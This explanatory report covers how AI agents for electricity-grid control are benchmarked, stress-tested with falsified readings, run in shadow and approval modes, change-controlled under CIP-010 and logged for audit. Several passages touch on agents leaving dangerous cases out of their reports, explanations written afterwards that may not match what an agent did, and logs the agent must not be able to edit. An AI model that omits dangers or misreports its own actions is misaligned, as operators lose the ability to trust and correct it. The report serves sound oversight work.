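In an offline test, the agent works on stored grid cases and a program scores the results. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous double failures on a standard 39-node grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers, which make 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 pairs. An agent could rank the pairs with rough screening tools but could calculate only 80 exactly, and then had to submit the 20 it considered worst. A submitted pair counted only if the agent had calculated it, so a correct guess earned no credit.

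| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and submitted |
|---|---|
| Script that picks the most heavily loaded lines | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Script that mixes three screening rules | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The best language model did worse than a very simple script. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across eight versions of the grid. Command-R calculated 13% of the worst pairs but usually didn't submit a report, so an operator would usually have received nothing. None of the language models tried to fix the problems they found.

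Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate:

false-safe rate = dangerous cases missing from the agent's evidence-backed report ÷ all dangerous cases.

An operator is likely to treat a failure that is not in the report as harmless, so the false-safe rate matters more for oversight than the average score. Measuring it properly requires a report with room for every dangerous pair. In this test, 52 pairs counted as dangerous but the report had room for only 20, so even a perfect agent would have had a false-safe rate of 32 ÷ 52, or 62%.

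*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of task, from setting relays to restoring supply after a fault. A program scores each answer by recalculating the physics, and the agent's explanation does not affect the score. The benchmark can also generate new cases from a secret random seed, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum, but the tasks are compact and the scoring does not use a full grid simulator. Sometimes every agent failed the same task, and in one case this exposed a fault in the scoring program. A company that writes its own tests should expect to find similar faults in its scoring.

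Newer agents do very well on single studies. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, combined eight benchmarks into 519 tasks. An agent fully passed a task only if its answer was right and its recorded tool calls showed that it had run the right study on the right state of the grid. The agent built by their own company, Grid Agents, fully passed 516. Codex CLI, a general coding agent using GPT-6.1 sol, had an overall score of 99.4%, but passed only 90 of the 109 tasks on grids with more than 2,000 nodes. Models without tools scored at most 41%.

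These scores don't overturn the result for double failures, because Huang and colleagues replaced that search with simpler checks of single outages. Three failures in 519 tasks is also close to the one-in-200 error rate assumed in earlier examples.

An agent should stay at this stage if it performs worse than a simple script, leaves a dangerous case out of its report, or reaches the right answer by analysing the wrong grid.

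### A month on a simulated grid

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests agents that have to keep acting. It was developed with staff from grid companies including RTE, and has 39 tasks on simulated grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. The agent can act every five minutes for about four weeks, by switching or changing generation. The agent's score is its survival rate, the share of that time before the grid fails to meet demand or splits into parts.

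The best agent scored 0.99 on the 14-substation grid. On the larger grids no agent scored above 0.29, which means lasting about eight days. The agents used standard reinforcement-learning methods and trained for at most 48 hours, so a specialised agent might last longer. Requiring the agent to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity raised the best method's score on the small grid from 0.74 to 0.99. Agents trained with explicit penalties for overloads or lost supply did worse, and still broke the limits often.

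Real grids are harder than simulated ones. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a 118-substation grid real-size, but Marchesini and colleagues put real networks at hundreds to thousands of nodes. Their simulator uses synthetic demand and generation. It disconnects lines at random, whereas operators must be ready for the loss of any element. It also lets an agent connect any equipment to either busbar, which many real substations don't allow.

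Most of these tests also leave out the seconds after a disturbance, when the grid may become unstable. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) begins to cover this period, starting with whether agents can find faults in the models that engineers use to study it. In a benchmark task, the agent is also told that there is a problem to solve, but in a control room somebody has to notice the problem first, perhaps from a telephone call that contradicts the screen.

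### Robustness and resilience

Testers can bring a simulation closer to real conditions by falsifying the agent's readings while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* reports such a test with a congestion agent on the 14-node grid, averaged over 35 runs of up to four weeks. Robustness means that the agent keeps performing well despite the false readings. Its measures include the number of decisions that change, how long the grid survives, and

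lost reward = total reward with true readings − total reward with false readings.

Resilience means recovering after performance has dropped. The main measures are how long performance takes to reach its lowest point after the first false reading, and how long it then takes to reach its best recovered level.

Random faults, such as a missing measurement, lasted half an hour on average. When a new fault had a 20% chance of appearing at each step, the grid survived for about 95% as long as normal. A program that had learned when and how to attack cut survival time to less than 30% of normal. It changed 53 of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with six for the random faults. Testing with random faults alone would therefore have made the agent look much safer against a deliberate attack than it was.

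With random faults at the 20% level, performance took an average of 479 five-minute steps (about 40 hours) to reach its lowest point and another 527 (about 44 hours) to recover. An operator would have taken over long before that. A company supervising an agent would learn more from measuring the time until the first unsafe proposal and whether the agent warned anyone first. The study leaves the pass marks for future work with the agent's intended users, so for now each company has to choose its own.

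### Simulator exercises with operators

Simulator exercises show how people will use the agent, which offline tests cannot. A crew works with the agent in a replica control room while instructors introduce faults, bad readings and wrong proposals. The company can measure how many wrong proposals the crew members catch, how long they take to regain control, and whether they can find the stop button during an alarm flood. The exercise can also serve as the check that NERC's training standard requires when an operator's task changes.

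The exercise should compare the crews' work with and without the agent. Half the crews should start with the agent and half without it, because otherwise practice could explain any improvement, as it could in the ACAT pilot. Even then, the results will overstate how well the crews would do in real operation, because crews expect trouble in an exercise. The exercise also won't test any fault that nobody foresaw.

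The agent isn't ready for live data if crews do worse with it than without it, or cannot take over in the time available. If the screen caused the problem, the company can redesign it and repeat the exercise, but if the agent's proposals did, the company should go back to testing the agent on offline cases.

### Shadow operation

Shadow operation means running the agent on live data and recording its proposals without carrying them out. It is the first stage that exposes the agent to late measurements, wrongly recorded switches and the company's own abbreviations. It shows how often the agent would interrupt operators and whether it detects the events that made them act.

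Operators should not see the agent's proposals during the test, because once they do, the agent is in advice mode. Afterwards, engineers can compare what the agent proposed with what the operator did, preferably without knowing which was which. Where the two differ, either could be wrong, so the engineers should run both actions through a full power-flow study.

The main weakness of shadow operation is that the grid follows the operator's decisions, not the agent's. Suppose the agent would have opened a line at 10:00 but the operator left it closed. The agent's proposal at 10:05 is then based on a grid with the line still closed, although its own action would have opened it. Shadow operation can therefore test single steps but not the sequences of actions that an autonomous agent would produce. It also doesn't show whether operators would have caught the agent's bad proposals.

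A single proposal that passed the pre-execution check but would have broken N-1 security is enough reason to stop and find the cause. If the agent handled the data badly, engineers can turn the data from that hour into a new offline test case that later versions must pass.

### Approval mode and bounded authority

In approval mode, the company sees the real effects of the agent's actions for the first time, but only for actions that an operator released. A low refusal rate can mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them. To find out which, the company could occasionally insert a wrong proposal that the release program will block regardless of the operator's answer. This carries some risk to trust, as Bainbridge warned, and operators should agree to it beforehand. The company can also compare review times with the time needed to read a plan. If a plan takes 40 seconds to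 read and operators typically release it after five, their approvals are not evidence that the plan was sound.

The stage also fails if operators avoid the agent, as Swissgrid's operators did, because a year of unread proposals gives little evidence of how people review them.

An agent's first permission to act autonomously should be narrow, such as switching three reactors in one district during the day. Only this stage can show how the agent's actions affect its later ones, how it interacts with automatic controllers, and how much it wears out the equipment. It can't show how the agent would act with control of 60 breakers, or in a storm if the company withdraws the agent's authority during storms.

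The agent should lose its authority immediately if it acts on stale data or if a command outside its limits reaches the equipment. It should then return to the testing stage that could have revealed the fault, such as shadow operation for stale data or the simulator for a handover that confused the operator.

### The rule of three

Even if an agent has not failed in testing, the company needs to know how high its failure rate could be. By the rule of three, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. To show that the agent makes fewer than one dangerous proposal in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

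An agent that makes 80 proposals a day would take 375 days to complete 30,000 trials. At the limit of one dangerous proposal in 10,000, it would still make one about every four months.

Most of those trials would also come from routine hours. If one proposal in 1,000 occurs during a serious emergency, the 30,000 clean trials include only 30 from emergencies. The failure rate in emergencies could then still be as high as 10%, however many routine trials are added.

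Simulation can produce 30,000 emergencies in a weekend, but they may be nearly the same emergency. Suppose engineers take 30 recorded disturbances and make 1,000 versions of each by slightly changing demand. An agent that handles one version will probably handle its neighbours. Statisticians allow for this with

effective trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*],

where *m* is the number of versions in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.5, the 30,000 simulations are worth about 60 independent trials, which puts the upper limit at 5%. Even with *r* = 0.1 they are worth only about 300. Engineers would learn more from 300 quite different disturbances than from another 30,000 versions of the same 30. They would still be missing the disturbances that nobody has imagined, such as a blackout from high voltage before April 2025.

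A company can reduce the amount of testing by adding an independent check on the agent's proposals. If the check stops 95% of dangerous proposals, the agent needs a failure rate below one in 500 to meet the same target, which takes about 1,500 trials without a failure to demonstrate. The company then also has to prove that the check stops 95%, and errors in records that both the agent and the check use will still get through.

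### Change control under CIP-010

Evidence about an agent applies to the version the company tested. NERC's standard CIP-010 governs changes to the protected computer systems that monitor and control the grid. According to NERC's *Reliability Standards CIP-010-3*, an older version, the standard's purpose is to prevent and detect unauthorised changes that could lead to misoperation or instability.

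The company keeps a baseline, a record of how each system is set up. The baseline includes custom software, open network ports and security patches, according to a guide from MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies. The company must authorise and document any departure from the baseline. It must update the record within 30 days of a change, according to the entry *CIP-010-4 1.3* in myctrl.tools' online catalogue of the current rules.

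The company must also test changes to some systems. *GCR_Workbook_Digital*, an audit workbook, calls for proof that the test confirmed the change had not weakened the required security controls. The workbook doesn't cover the quality of the system's decisions, so a new language model could propose the wrong line twice as often as the old one and still pass, provided its installation left the security controls intact.

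The standard predates language-model agents, and neither NERC nor FERC appears to have ruled on how it applies to the parts of such an agent. The following reading is plausible for an agent that the company treats as part of a protected system.

| Update | Does CIP-010 cover it? | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| New model on the company's own servers | Probably, as software | Any decision |
| Vendor replaces a model that it hosts | Uncertain, and the company may not notice | Any decision |
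| Reworded instructions (the prompt) | Uncertain | Which studies the agent runs and when it asks for help |
| New version of the power-flow program | Yes, as software | Every calculated flow |
| New line rating in the grid database | Probably not, because it is data | Which actions appear safe |

For testing, the company should treat all five as changes to the agent, for the same reason that a PRC-012 review would have to treat a reworded instruction as a change of logic.

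How much testing to repeat depends on the change. After correcting one line rating, engineers can rerun the cases in which that line matters. A new model should go back at least to offline cases and shadow operation. Engineers can compare the old and new versions efficiently by giving both the same month of recorded situations, about 2,400 at 80 a day, and reading every case where their proposals differ. They should also run the old version twice. If its two runs differ in 2% of cases, a 2% difference between the versions may not be due to the change, while a 5% difference would give engineers 120 cases to read. They also need to keep the old version ready to reinstall.

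A vendor that replaces its model without notice defeats these controls, so the contract should require notice and a fixed version. To address the wider problem of supply-chain risk, FERC (2025) gave NERC 18 months from September 2025 to close gaps in the relevant rules, which include CIP-010. NERC's *CIP-010-5*, due to replace the current version in 2028, is still a cybersecurity standard. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, a trade article about an inquiry in Arizona, predicts that regulators will want more and advises companies to log every retraining and update as they would a change to a relay setting.

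### What a log must hold

Suppose an operator releases the Seattle–Renton plan at 03:40 and the neighbour's line overloads. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need at least these records.

| Record | For the Seattle–Renton plan |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The grid data with the time of each measurement, and every alarm or note the agent read |
| Versions | The model, prompt, tools and settings in use |
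| Tool calls | Each study with its exact inputs and full results, including failed runs |
| Proposal | The commands, the result of the check, and the screen as the operator saw it |
| Operator's response | Who answered, when, which pages they opened and any reason they gave |
| Outcome | Switch positions, flows and the next contingency analysis |

If the tool calls are missing from the records, nobody can tell whether the agent never studied the neighbour's line or studied it and ignored the result. The first fault calls for better data or another tool, and the second calls for a different model or prompt. The second fault was common in *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse power equipment, where records of the agents' steps showed that many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

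The log has to store the agent's original results, because rerunning the agent may produce a different answer. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes this to models that vary from run to run and to the data, configurations and policies around them. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is no substitute, because it is new output and may not match what happened.

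A separate program should write the log and stamp the times, and the agent should not be able to edit it. In 2003, investigators could not be sure when a FirstEnergy operator had written the entry about the lost alarms. The log should also save the agent's inputs at regular intervals when the agent proposes nothing. Otherwise it will contain no record of an omission, such as the agent not mentioning a failing transformer. A company can test its log by choosing five old proposals each month and asking someone who wasn't on shift to reconstruct them.

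Few companies may be able to pass such a test. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions, though this was a personal judgement, not a survey result. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) also reports that three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee the activities of accounts belonging to agents and other AI tools. That figure covers organisations in general, and grid companies may be stricter.

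### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator launched an audit of how electricity, gas and water companies use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes the order in detail. The regulator gave the companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it. It will compare these with common frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include hallucinations, wrong settings, cyberattacks and systems that fail outside familiar conditions.

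The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. This covers both demand forecasts and agents that switch lines, so the lists will be long and most entries will have little to do with control rooms. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told the outlet it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early.

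The 60 days ended in mid-November, and the regulator does not appear to have published any findings yet. The lists should at least reveal AI built into other products that companies have bought. EEPower says managers often don't know they have this AI. To find out whether a company can account for a particular decision, the regulator would have to choose one and ask for its log.
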